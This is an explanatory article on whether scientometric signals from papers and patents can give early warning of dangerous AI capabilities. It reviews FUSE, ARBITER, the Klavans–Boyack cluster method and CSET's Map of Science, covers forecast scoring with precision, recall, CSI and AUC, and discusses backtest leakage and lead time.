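# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from publication and patent signals

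## What publication and patent signals measure and how forecasts are scored

Scientometrics is the statistical study of papers and patents, which record much of the work that researchers and companies do. One branch of it tries to forecast, from everything published so far, which lines of research are about to grow quickly or produce a breakthrough. Governments have funded such work for decades, largely to reduce the chance that new technology will surprise them. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) traces the effort from a US National Science Foundation programme of the 1960s to Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which the research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2017. The early projects studied a few dozen technologies case by case. Newer methods score every topic in a database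 of tens of millions of papers, so researchers can check how often the forecasts come true.

The same methods might warn of dangerous capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning things an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. One example is autonomous hacking, in which an AI system breaks into a defended computer network and takes control of it without human guidance. Another is giving someone without specialist training practical guidance to make or modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. A capability test checks directly whether a model can do such a thing, by trying the model on the task or on a safe substitute. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and defences against a new kind of attack may take years to build. A warning from the research literature would therefore be useful if it came before the test. Whether papers and patents can provide one depends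 first on what they measure.

### What counts as emergence

Forecasters in this field look for emergence, the appearance and fast growth of a new, coherent line of research or technology. For a long time they used the word without agreeing on what it meant. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, collected twelve earlier definitions and drew five attributes from them:

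- radical novelty: the technology does a job by a different basic principle from the one before, or moves into a domain where nobody had used it (wireless began as laboratory equipment and became new again when engineers applied it to telegraphy, then to voice, then to data);
- relatively fast growth, in comparison with other technologies in the same domain;
- coherence that lasts: a community and a vocabulary form around the technology, and it separates from the fields it came from;
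- prominent impact, on a single domain or on the whole economy and society;
- uncertainty and ambiguity, because most of the impact still lies ahead and different groups expect different things from it.

Rotolo and colleagues judged scientometric methods suitable for measuring the growth, novelty and coherence of emerging technologies, but found almost no attempts to use them to measure uncertainty or impact. Yet of the twelve definitions of emerging technologies, nine mention impact and seven mention uncertainty, while only three mention growth and two mention novelty. A forecast of growth therefore covers a measurable part of emergence but not impact, which matters most for a question about danger.

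Publication and patent counts are also late signals. In the typical life cycle that Rotolo and colleagues describe, a technology is most novel before it starts to grow. Publications and patents take off later, once a community has formed and some competing approaches have dropped out. Because an analyst has little to count at the early stage, Rotolo and colleagues recommend using news articles, editorials and reviews to judge novelty then. Citation maps can show novelty and coherence quite well, but mostly in hindsight.

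An emergence indicator is a number that analysts compute from papers or patents to try to detect emergence early. Dolamic, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues built one at the Swiss defence agency armasuisse and described it in *Automated Identification of Emerging Technologies* (2024). They use US patents, Wikipedia, and papers on arXiv, a free repository where researchers post work, usually before peer review. For novelty, they take the percentage of a technology's mentions that falls in each of the last ten years, multiply it by a weight that rises from 1 for the oldest year to 10 for the newest, and add the results. A technology whose mentions all fall in the latest year scores 1,000 in a given dataset, and one with evenly spread mentions scores 550. The growth score depends on the slope of the yearly counts and the curve that fits them best, with exponential growth scoring higher than linear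 growth. For impact, they use Wikipedia page views, which measure public curiosity rather than the change in an economy or a field that Rotolo and colleagues had in mind. The indicator does not include a measure of uncertainty.

### The raw signals

The simplest signal is the number of papers on a topic each year. That count can rise just because the databases grow, so Klavans and colleagues use the topic's share of all papers from that year. They call growth exceptional when this share rises by at least 8% a year over three years.

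AI has recently made paper counts harder to interpret. Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make research faster. Avasthi (2026), who criticizes arXiv's response, says arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. Using the category's share of submissions does not solve the problem, because a sixfold rise while total submissions doubled still triples the share. That is growth of roughly 75% a year, far beyond the threshold for extreme growth. Counts don't distinguish new research from similar research spread over more papers. Changes to arXiv's rules also make counts from different periods less comparable. arXiv first stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not already passed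 peer review, as The Decoder reported. Since 1 October 2026 it has also limited each author to two new papers a month, so later counts will partly reflect that limit.

Citations show which papers are related. A direct-citation map links each paper to the papers in its reference list. Co-citation links two papers when later papers cite both of them, and bibliographic coupling links two papers whose reference lists overlap. An algorithm can then divide the network into research clusters, which are groups of papers on one problem, sometimes using the papers' text as well. Co-citation is slower to give early warning because its links form only as later papers come out, while the other two methods can link a paper on the day it is published, using its reference list.

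The age of the references is also informative, because papers in a young field have little old work to cite. Klavans and colleagues average the reciprocal of each reference's age, so a one-year-old reference contributes 1 and a ten-year-old reference contributes 0.1. They then compare a cluster's current figure with its own ten-year average. A jump suggests that an established group of researchers has found something new to build on, even if the number of papers has not changed yet.

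New terms can also be a signal. Co-word analysis maps which terms occur together in documents, while other methods score each term separately. In *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, Porter, Garner and colleagues look for terms in abstracts that show novelty, persistence, growth and a community of users. They acknowledge that these criteria conflict. Novelty favours a sudden spike, while persistence requires activity over several years, and a method that ignored persistence would have rated cold fusion as an emerging topic. They use a test period of three base years and seven active years because shorter periods gave much noisier results. A term therefore needs some history before it can score well, and they concede that they are probably tracking the prominence of ideas more than their emergence.

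Patents record inventions that somebody thought worth paying to protect. Analysts often count only the first filing for each invention, so that an invention protected in several countries is counted once. They also use citations between patents much as they use citations between papers. One method that Rotolo and colleagues review starts from "hot" patents, the ones cited most heavily by patents from the last two years, and forms clusters around them. Patents are closer to products than papers are, but they cover inventions unevenly, since a company may prefer to keep a method secret.

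### How late the signals arrive

Preprints, which authors post before peer review, are the fastest source. According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper normally becomes public between six hours and a little over three days after submission, unless moderators hold it back. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports that most computer science authors who use arXiv post before formal publication. This means that open AI research can become public very soon after the paper is finished.

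Journals take much longer. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* found a median of 166 days from posting on bioRxiv, a preprint repository for biology, to journal publication. In *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022) found a median of 178 days for COVID-19 research, even though authors and editors had strong reasons to hurry. Only 20% of the 39,243 preprints they followed had reached a journal, so an analyst who relied on journals would have missed most of this literature. Times also vary widely between journals. *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy* gives a range of 35 to 353 days for the complete process, and *Hold On Hope* reports a median of over a year at *Nature Cell Biology* for the past five years.

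Published papers can also take time to enter the database the analyst uses. Klavans and colleagues built a map of science from Scopus, a large commercial index of papers. The map eventually held about 2.45 million papers from 2015, but the January 2016 update included only 69% of them. An analyst comparing years then would have seen output fall by 29% between 2014 and 2015, although no such fall had occurred. Using each field's share of papers corrects for this only if the database adds papers from all fields at the same speed.

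Patent offices usually keep an application confidential until they publish it 18 months after the first filing. A US applicant who does not seek protection abroad can ask the office to keep the application unpublished until it grants the patent. Analysts who use only granted patents, as Dolamic and colleagues do, must also wait for the examination to finish, and citations from later patents take even longer to appear. Research from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may never appear at all.

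### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst follows 1,000 topics, 15 of which will have extreme growth in the next three years. The analyst issues 23 warnings, and 8 prove right.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| No warning | 7 | 970 | 977 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of warnings that prove correct, here 8 out of 23, or 35%. Recall is the share of events that had a warning, here 8 out of 15, or 53%. The base rate is the share of all topics where the event happens, here 1.5%. Picking 23 topics at random would give about 0.35 correct warnings on average, so 8 is about 23 times as many as expected by chance.

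Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that were correct, is 97.8%. An analyst who never issued a warning would score 98.5%, because when events are rare, accuracy mostly measures how many topics are quiet. Radaelli and Lynch (2025) encountered this problem in *The Statistical Validation of Innovation Lens* with a tool they developed to predict where highly cited papers will appear. At some settings, the tool's accuracy was barely distinguishable from a simple baseline's, although its precision was notably higher.

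The Critical Success Index (CSI), a measure from weather forecasting, leaves the 970 correctly ignored topics out. It divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses: 8 / (8 + 15 + 7), or 27%. If TP stands for correct warnings, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, its relation to precision and recall follows in one line:

1/CSI = (TP + FP + FN)/TP = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP − 1 = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

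In the example, this gives 2.875 + 1.875 − 1 = 3.75, and 1/3.75 is again 27%. CSI can therefore never exceed the lower of precision and recall. A method with 90% precision and 10% recall, for example, has a CSI of just under 10%. Klavans and colleagues base their benchmark on forecasts of major storms three days ahead, where about one warning in three is right and forecasters miss about half of the storms. This gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, or a CSI of 25%, the threshold used in FUSE.

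CSI treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which may not suit the user. Radaelli and Lynch have investors in mind, who waste money on a false alarm but have many other opportunities if they miss one. An official watching for new routes to a biological weapon might well accept twenty false alarms to avoid one miss, if someone has time to check them all.

The base rate also depends on which topics the analyst puts in the pool. The example's 1.5% is realistic if the pool is all the clusters that Klavans and colleagues tracked, since about 1.5% of them had at least 20 papers in the forecast year and went on to extreme growth. If the pool contains only clusters of that size, the rate for 2013 was 1,177 out of 27,302, or 4.3%. Among those whose share of all papers was at its highest yet in 2013, it was 18%. A method that is right one time in three beats a base rate of 1.5% by a factor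 of 22, but it beats 18% by a factor of less than two. An analyst could therefore match much of that method's accuracy by simply listing the topics that are still rising. Many studies of emerging technologies offer no base rate because, as Rotolo and colleagues point out, they examine technologies that did emerge, without a comparison group of those that might have.

Many forecasting papers report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). A typical method gives every topic a score, and the analyst issues a warning for topics that score above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises recall, but it also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of topics without an event that receive a warning. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate for all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen topic with an event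 scores higher than a randomly chosen topic without one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

A method can have a high AUC and still give very few correct warnings. Suppose a method ranks the same 1,000 topics with 79 quiet topics at the top, then all 15 events, then the other 906 quiet topics. Every event outranks 906 of the 985 quiet topics, so the AUC is 0.92, yet the first 23 warnings would all be wrong. Catching all 15 events would take 94 warnings, with a precision of 16%. This ranking is contrived, but the reason for the high AUC is general. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the very large number of quiet topics, so 79 false alarms amount to only 8%, even though they outnumber the events by five to one.

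### Backtests and leakage

Waiting to see whether a method's forecasts come true can take years, so analysts usually run a backtest, in which they make a forecast from old data and compare it with what then happened. The main hazard is leakage, where information from after the forecast date gets into the test and makes the method look more accurate than it is.

Leakage can be hard to prevent. Klavans and colleagues drew a map of science from data up to 2018, and sorted the papers of 2010 into clusters partly using 39 million citations from later papers. They estimate that new citations would move less than 1% of papers to another cluster each year, but they have not measured the effect on the accuracy scores. They consider forecasts free of leakage only for years after the map was made. Their test also sets the number of warnings at 1.5 times the number of events that occurred. A forecaster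 could not have known that number at the time, but could have made a decent guess from the fairly stable base rate.

Radaelli and Lynch backtested their tool for every month from 2010 to 2024, using papers up to that month to predict highly cited work in the following 24 months. They had also tried comparing it with imaginary researchers who follow trends by choosing topics that already have highly cited papers. They rejected that comparison as invalid because the citation counts dated from August 2025, so nobody choosing a topic years earlier could have seen them. Later information may still have leaked into their test in other ways. They chose the tool's settings by searching over the same months for which they report results. The tool also represents the text of papers with a language model, which may have been trained on writing from after the forecast date. Radaelli and Lynch got similar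 results with models trained five years earlier, which reduces this last concern for the end of the period but less so for the years before 2020.

Scoring rules also differ. If a prediction lands near a paper that becomes highly cited, Radaelli and Lynch also count later papers close to the prediction as correct, even when few people cite them. They argue that follow-up work shows the importance of a breakthrough, but they estimate that the rule increases the number of correct warnings about ten times faster than the number of misses. Precision figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

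### Lead time

Lead time is the date of the event minus the date of a usable warning. A warning becomes usable once the data behind it have arrived and someone has analysed them, which means subtracting each delay:

lead time = date of event − (date of the research + publication delay + indexing delay + time for analysis)

The subtraction can remove much of the apparent notice. A forecast of growth from 2015 to 2018 is nominally three years ahead, but in the database that Klavans and colleagues used, coverage of 2015 papers became nearly complete only with the May 2017 update. A forecaster who waited for that update would have had about 19 months left until the end of 2018, before allowing time for analysis. One who forecast in January 2016 would have kept almost the full three years, but with nearly a third of the latest papers missing.

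The word "event" also needs defining, since it may refer to a discovery, specialists' recognition of its importance, a working system or wide use. For example, researchers might make a discovery in January 2020, specialists might recognise its importance in January 2021, a working system might follow in January 2023, and wide use might begin in January 2025. A usable warning in January 2022 would be two years late for the discovery and one year late for its recognition, but one year early for the working system and three years early for wide use. The same forecast could therefore count as a failure or a success, depending on which event is chosen. For a dangerous capability, the working system is usually the most relevant event, because misuse of a single system may be enough to cause harm.

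Few backtests use that date. Klavans and colleagues predict growth in a topic's share of papers, and Radaelli and Lynch predict citations. Dolamic and colleagues compared their results with market research firms' lists of emerging technologies and found high precision but low recall. Agreement with such lists shows that a method can identify technologies analysts have already recognised, but not whether it could have identified them earlier.

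### From a signal to a danger

For a rise in papers or patents to serve as a warning of danger, four links have to hold.

The link from signal to topic growth holds if the indicator correctly predicts which topics will expand. Analysts can check this by counting papers a few years later. Most of the precision, recall and CSI figures for growth forecasts measure only this link.

Topic growth must then go together with technical advance, but papers may also multiply because money is available or a subject is in fashion. Rotolo and colleagues note that the promoters of a technology have good reason to overstate its promise, and that a label such as nanotechnology can cover quite different projects. Growth may also follow an advance, whereas a forecaster needs it to come first. Klavans and colleagues describe how large numbers of researchers moved over from neighbouring topics after the discovery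 in 2004 of a scalable way to make graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Technology can also advance without a scientific breakthrough. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of aircraft builders in the 1930s, who gained a good deal of aerodynamic efficiency by replacing dome-headed rivets with flush ones.

Next, the advance must become a capability in a working system. A technique that succeeds in a paper may require years of engineering, or computing power that few organisations can afford, before a system can use it reliably. It may also work only on the problems its inventors chose. Researchers can find out whether a particular model has the capability by testing it, but not by counting papers.

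Finally, whether a capability becomes a danger depends largely on who has access to the system, what safeguards it has and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. A person with good written instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill.

The losses at each link multiply. If one warning in three is followed by topic growth, and half of the cases carry over at each of the three later links, one warning in 24 ends in a danger. The halves are illustrative, but one in three is about the target that forecasters of research growth have set themselves. Recall can also be lower, because a dangerous capability may come from work that never formed a growing topic in the public record.

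## Growth forecasts for research clusters, from FUSE to the Map of Science

FUSE was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Before FUSE, analysts who wanted to know which technologies were emerging relied on specialists who read through one field at a time, often in a hurry, and seldom checked their judgements against later events. IARPA wanted software that could scan the world's papers and patents in English and Chinese and pick out technical terms that showed signs of emergence, with evidence for each that an analyst could examine. It asked for forecasts two to five years ahead.

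IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* programme began with the hypothesis that technical emergence leaves traces in public papers and patents. This assumption is reasonable for most of science, though it excludes whatever developers keep secret. The harder question was whether the traces appear early enough to be useful, and FUSE had trouble finding a way to measure this.

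Klavans and colleagues, one of whom was the founding manager of FUSE, say the programme's main difficulty was defining success, which meant deciding what would prove a system right when it nominated a term as emerging. The FUSE teams compared their rankings with expert opinion, and later with how often people went on to use each term. They also tried many statistical measures. Rare terms distorted the growth rates, because a term that goes from one mention to three has tripled. Results depended on where the teams drew the line between emerging and not emerging, and later information leaked into the training data. The scores also had to make sense to the analysts who would use the system. FUSE eventually adopted the comparison with storm forecasts and its CSI threshold of 25%, because most people have a sense of how hard major storms are to predict.

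### Forecasts of single terms

BAE Systems, a defence contractor, built a FUSE system called ARBITER. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues explain how it works in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*. The software extracts technical terms from the full text of papers and patents and computes more than 200 indicators for them. Many are simple yearly counts, such as the number of inventors or companies that use the term. Others rely on wording. For example, "we used X for" suggests X is already a working tool, while "consists of X" suggests X has become a component of something else. A Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of an outcome from many related pieces of evidence, then combines 30 to 50 of these indicators into a forecast.

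Babko-Malaya and colleagues tested ARBITER on patents. They gave it everything up to a chosen year and checked whether the use of each term had risen significantly three years later. Its precision was 52% and its recall 49% on English patents, compared with 61% and 47% on Chinese patents. These give CSIs of about 34% and 36%, well above the FUSE threshold. But Babko-Malaya and colleagues think precision was higher on Chinese patents mostly because more of the Chinese terms were rising. How much better than guessing either result is therefore depends on the share of terms in each set that rose.

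The best predictor of future growth was past growth. Counts of how much inventors and companies already used a term had a correlation of about 0.5 with the later increase. Clues from wording added a little information, with a largest remaining correlation of 0.2 once the analysis allowed for earlier use. The indicators were also much better at predicting whether the use of a term would rise than by how much, though an analyst watching for a sudden technical advance would want to know the size of the increase. For the yearly number of mentions, the correlation was 0.53 with the direction of change but only 0.22 with the size of the increase among rising terms.

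Forecasts that rely on past growth can miss technologies that patents still rarely mention. In a small demonstration, Babko-Malaya and colleagues used data up to 2007 to score ten computing terms on their expected use in patents in 2010. "RFID antenna", a part of the tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods, scored highest at 0.60. "Quantum computing" scored zero because patents had rarely used the term by 2007, yet it had the most inventors of the ten who described it as an invention in its own right. The zero may well have been a fair forecast for 2010, but it would have been a poor guide for someone who wanted ten years' notice of quantum computers.

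A team led by Columbia University tried to predict which terms would spread through leading journals. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, took 5,923 terms and made forecasts from data up to 2003 for each year from 2004 to 2007. They counted the papers that used each term in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. If r is a weighted average of the yearly counts up to 2003, and f is the same average up to the forecast year, the term's growth score is

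(1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

or zero if f is smaller than r or smaller than 1. The second factor deals with the problem of rare terms. A term that doubles from 1 to 2 papers scores 0.25, while one that doubles from 10 to 20 scores 0.475. "MicroRNA", the name of a class of small molecules that regulate genes, had a score of 0.55 in 2004 and 0.91 in 2007.

For 2007, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between terms. Using only the text of the papers gave a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.32 using only information about authors, citations and journals, even though McKeown and colleagues had the full text of only 3.8 million articles and the other information for 48 million.

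This test was easier than a real forecast would have been. The list of terms came from papers published between 1991 and 2007, and the team left out rare terms because it could not have seen them emerge within that period. A forecaster in 2003 would not have known which rare terms to leave out. The model also trained on some of the terms and predicted the others over the same years, so it could learn from what had happened to similar terms by 2007.

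### From citations to clusters

Single terms are an awkward unit for forecasting, because researchers may use several names for one technology or one name for several. Klavans and colleagues forecast the growth of research clusters instead. They took the idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who thought that researchers form communities of perhaps a hundred people around shared problems. Kuhn suggested finding these communities partly through citations.

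Klavans and colleagues made two direct-citation maps of science from Scopus, using an algorithm that groups papers that have many links to each other and few to other papers. The older map, built in 2013 with papers from 1996 to 2012, has 91,726 clusters. The newer one, from 2019, divides 43 million papers with about a billion citation links into 104,677 clusters.

New papers were added to the older map without redrawing it. Each paper joined the cluster that its references had the most links to or, if it had no references, the cluster with the most similar text. Later citations therefore can't influence where a new paper goes, but no new cluster can form until somebody builds a new map. Until then, the first papers in a new line of research end up in older clusters, where they may be hard to notice.

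### The growth rule and the score

The 8% rule for extreme growth comes from business, where companies have long used 10% annual growth to identify promising markets. Since the total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, 8% growth in a topic's share of papers is roughly 10% growth in its number of papers. At that rate, the topic's share rises by 26% over three years. This is a fairly low threshold for "extreme" growth, and many topics that meet it will not be undergoing any technical upheaval.

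Growth counts from the cluster's best year so far, which may be earlier than the forecast year. If P is the peak year, T the target year three years after the forecast, and S the cluster's share of all papers in a given year, the annual growth rate is

(S in year T ÷ S in year P)^(1/(T − P)) − 1

One of Klavans and colleagues' example clusters peaked in 2012 and then shrank until 2014. It grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017, but by only 6.3% a year measured from the peak, so it did not qualify as extreme growth. Measuring from the peak excludes ordinary recoveries, but it also makes the method slower to detect extreme growth in a topic whose output goes up and down.

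Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators with probit regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They added the indicators one at a time, starting with the most informative, and stopped when another one would have improved the result only slightly. Four remained:

- stage, with a weight of 0.292, is 1 divided by one more than the number of years since the peak, so a cluster at its peak gets 1 and a cluster three years past it gets 0.25;
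- paper vitality, with a weight of 0.473, measures how young the cluster's papers from the past ten years are, by averaging 1/(age + 1);
- change in reference vitality, with a weight of 0.100, is the jump towards newer references compared with the cluster's own ten-year average;
- top-journal papers, with a weight of 0.113, is the logarithm of the number of papers in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.

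Before applying the weights, they express each indicator as a number of standard deviations above or below the average cluster. The score is the weighted sum. For example, the cluster on software-defined networks, a way of controlling computer networks centrally through software, had the highest score in computing in 2014:

0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80

Its share of all papers then grew by 45.9% a year. Almost nine-tenths of the score comes from stage and paper vitality, which both reflect how many of the cluster's papers were recent, in this case most of them. As with ARBITER, the forecast largely projects recent growth forward.

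A cluster's stage alone is quite informative about its chance of extreme growth. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, the rate of extreme growth fell from 18% at the peak to 6.7% one year past it and 1.6% two years past it. Only four of the 13,150 clusters more than five years past their peak grew that fast. An analyst who issued a warning for every cluster at its peak would have caught 967 of the 1,177 cases of extreme growth with 5,397 warnings, for a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. These scores are a baseline for judging the more elaborate methods.

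### Accuracy by field

Because Klavans and colleagues always issue one and a half times as many warnings as there are events, recall is one and a half times precision. A field passes the FUSE test if at least a third of its warnings are right. The table gives their results for clusters with at least 20 papers, using the older map and 2014 as the forecast year. The base rates and the ratios in the last column are calculated from their counts of clusters and events.

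| Field | Clusters | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | 12 |
| Computing Technology | 3,261 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 8 |
| Applied Physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 8 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 17 |
| Infectious Disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 14 |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | 6 |
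| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | 8 |
| Basic Physics | 877 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 31 |
| Civics | 4,473 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 6 |

Six of the nine fields pass. Across all nine, about 35% of the warnings were right, and they covered 53% of the events, for a CSI of 27%. That is clearly better than the 17% from listing every cluster at its peak, although the baseline figure is for the previous year. Base rates also change how the fields rank. Medicine has lower precision than computing, but extreme growth is much rarer in medicine, so its warnings improve more on chance.

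Some of the differences depend on very few cases. Basic Physics passes with five correct warnings for ten events. Infectious Disease, which matters for biological weapons, fails with nine for 21 events, but would have passed with two more. Both results are reversed on the newer map.

Computing has enough events for firmer conclusions, and the method does well there. About 111 of its 258 warnings were right. In the computing discipline that covers computer vision and language, precision was 51% and recall was 77%. Eight of the ten highest-scoring clusters in computing had extreme growth, including the internet of things and malware on mobile phones. Research on the energy efficiency of mobile phone networks scored nearly as high, but its share shrank by 1% a year.

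Civics, which includes politics, law and economics, had the worst results. Klavans and colleagues suspect that early signs of growth in such fields appear in the news and on the internet before they appear in citations. They also noticed that the method works best in the fields whose papers are cited most by patents, but they don't claim that one causes the other.

### Small clusters and future citations

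All these figures leave out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. When Klavans and colleagues included them, neither map reached a CSI of 25% in any year, partly because the numbers are so small. A cluster with five papers qualifies if it has just seven papers three years later. Many small clusters also disappear after a few years, and some have no real subject. Two of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters on the newer map for 2014 contained papers that were only generally related, and both clusters shrank.

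Klavans and colleagues argue that a topic with so few papers is too small to interest the people who use such forecasts. That is probably true for investment or research policy. But a dangerous technique may need only a handful of papers, and the cut-off excludes the period when the earliest warning would come.

Leakage affects all the tests on the newer map because they are for years before 2018. On the older map, the tests for 2013 and 2014 are free of leakage, and the CSI for clusters of at least 20 papers was above the threshold in both years. It was below the threshold from 2010 to 2012, and Klavans and colleagues could not establish why.

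Unfortunately, they also used 2013 and 2014 to estimate the weights. A formula with four weights has little room to overfit 161,660 observations, so the harm is probably slight. But they acknowledge that they kept these indicators because they had worked on this map. A cleaner test would use the forecasts they published for 2018, whose top ten were mostly AI topics. They intended to score those forecasts once they had data up to 2021. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a proposal for testing early detection methods, describes this as the only line of work it found that judges its forecasts by an outside threshold, but it searched for the promised scores and found none.

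Klavans and colleagues recommend using the method for forecasts of three or four years. They consider publication data too slow for forecasts of less than two years, and they expect the clusters to change too much beyond five years, as researchers leave old problems and regroup around new ones. Even within the recommended range, they have no indicator for when researchers begin to leave a topic, so a cluster about to stall can look much like one that will keep growing.

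### The version at CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the method to a larger collection of papers. Klavans and colleagues had wondered whether Scopus covered Chinese AI research well enough. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) merged three international databases with a large Chinese one and sorted 104.9 million articles into 126,915 clusters.

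The wider coverage made forecasting harder. Rahkovsky and colleagues could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in the Chinese database to a paper, compared with about three-quarters in Web of Science, one of the international databases. With fewer links, the boundaries between clusters are less clear and their growth is harder to predict. They also kept the weights from the 2020 study instead of estimating new ones, but applied the weight of 0.1 to the age of the papers that cite a cluster instead of the change in the age of the cluster's references.

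They backtested the formula over 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, and repeated each test on nine maps that differed only in the clustering algorithm's random starting point. The average CSI was 17%, below the FUSE threshold and the same as listing every cluster at its peak in the Scopus data. If they issued one and a half warnings per event, as Klavans and colleagues did, a CSI of 17% would correspond to a precision of about 24% and a recall of 36%.

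For AI clusters, the average was slightly higher, at 19%, but individual results ranged from 8% to 43%. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the clustering, which grouped the AI papers differently on each run. Because the method's accuracy depends so heavily on a random starting point, it is hard to rely on for any one AI topic. An analyst could reduce this problem by making several maps and trusting only the warnings that appear on most of them.

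For their actual forecast, which covered May 2020 to May 2023, they selected the 2,000 highest-scoring clusters, or 3.6%, from the 55,975 with at least 20 papers in the previous twelve months. CSET opened its Map of Science to the public in October 2021 (CSET, 2023). Anyone can use it for free to search for clusters by subject, country and recent growth, and to find those forecast to have extreme growth.

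### Improvements field by field

CSET also paid the method's developers to improve it. Under this contract, Boyack and Klavans (2022) assembled 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*. They used 2016 as the forecast year and recorded which clusters had extreme growth over the next three and four years.

In later work on a Scopus map of the same size, they replaced the single formula with a separate one for each of 26 fields. Each formula used the two indicators, out of 123, that best predicted growth in its field. They also applied double exponential smoothing, which estimates a series' current level and trend and gives recent years more weight, to reduce the effect of any one unusual year on the forecast. These changes raised their accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6. The best indicators differed a good deal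 between fields, although neighbouring fields often had similar ones. This fits the earlier finding that a formula suited to computing and biochemistry did poorly in Civics.

There are 7,503 ways to pick two indicators out of 123, and a field may have only ten or twenty cases of extreme growth in a year, so some pairs will fit those cases by luck. Testing the chosen pairs on a different forecast year would show how much of the gain lasts.

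### The record in use

The public map continued to use the four-indicator formula. In 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that maintains the map, reported in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that the formula's precision had been only about 10%. Its CSI was therefore at most about 10%, compared with 17% in the backtest.

Whether the warnings were any better than chance depends on the base rate, which is the share of all clusters that had extreme growth. The same report puts it at just under 9%. If the same share applied to the clusters in the old forecasts, the formula was barely more accurate than choosing clusters at random.

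But the two figures probably describe different sets of clusters. The 9% comes from the data for a new model, which cover the forecast years 2015 to 2022 on the current map. The 10% is the record of the old formula, which CSET introduced on an earlier map. CSET has since begun to group papers by similar titles and abstracts as well as by citations, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

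The clusters may also differ in size. Rahkovsky and colleagues made forecasts only for clusters with at least 20 recent papers and expected 3% to 4% of them to have extreme growth, close to the 3.8% in the Scopus data for 2014. When Klavans and colleagues included small clusters and looked back from a finished map, the rate was often 5% or more. A figure near 9% could therefore include many small clusters to which the old formula was never applied. Against a base rate of 3.6%, a precision of 10% is nearly three times as good as chance, still far short of the ninefold improvement in the pooled Scopus results for 2014.

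Several things could have caused the decline. The weights came from another database, one indicator had changed, and the first forecast covered the pandemic, which disrupted publishing. Redrawing the map makes these causes difficult to separate. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes its clusters as a snapshot of current research. Their papers can change each time CSET regenerates them, so someone who noted a warning in 2021 cannot simply look up the same cluster in 2024.

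At a precision of 10%, an official looking for dangers would have a lot of checking to do. Of 2,000 warnings, about 200 would be followed by extreme growth. Under the same illustrative assumptions as before about how often topic growth leads to danger, one warning in 80 would be followed by a danger, instead of one in 24.

### The neural network

CSET has replaced the formula with a neural network, a model that learns from examples how to combine many inputs. The network uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, the history of its paper counts, its proportions of preprints and reviews, and the number of collaborations between countries. CSET also tried to improve the old type of model by removing weak features, but the Emerging Technology Observatory reports much larger gains from the network. However, the network's forecasts are harder to explain than a sum of four indicators,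 so the old formula comes closer to FUSE's goal of evidence that an analyst could examine.

CSET trained the network on forecasts from each year from 2015 to 2022 and what happened in the following three years. To stop the network from gaining accuracy by never predicting extreme growth, CSET repeated the examples of extreme growth until both outcomes were equally common in the training data. If the network estimates the chances correctly for this balanced data, it will predict extreme growth for any cluster whose real chance is above the base rate, such as a cluster with a 12% chance when the base rate is 9%. Users who want fewer false alarms would need a stricter cut-off.

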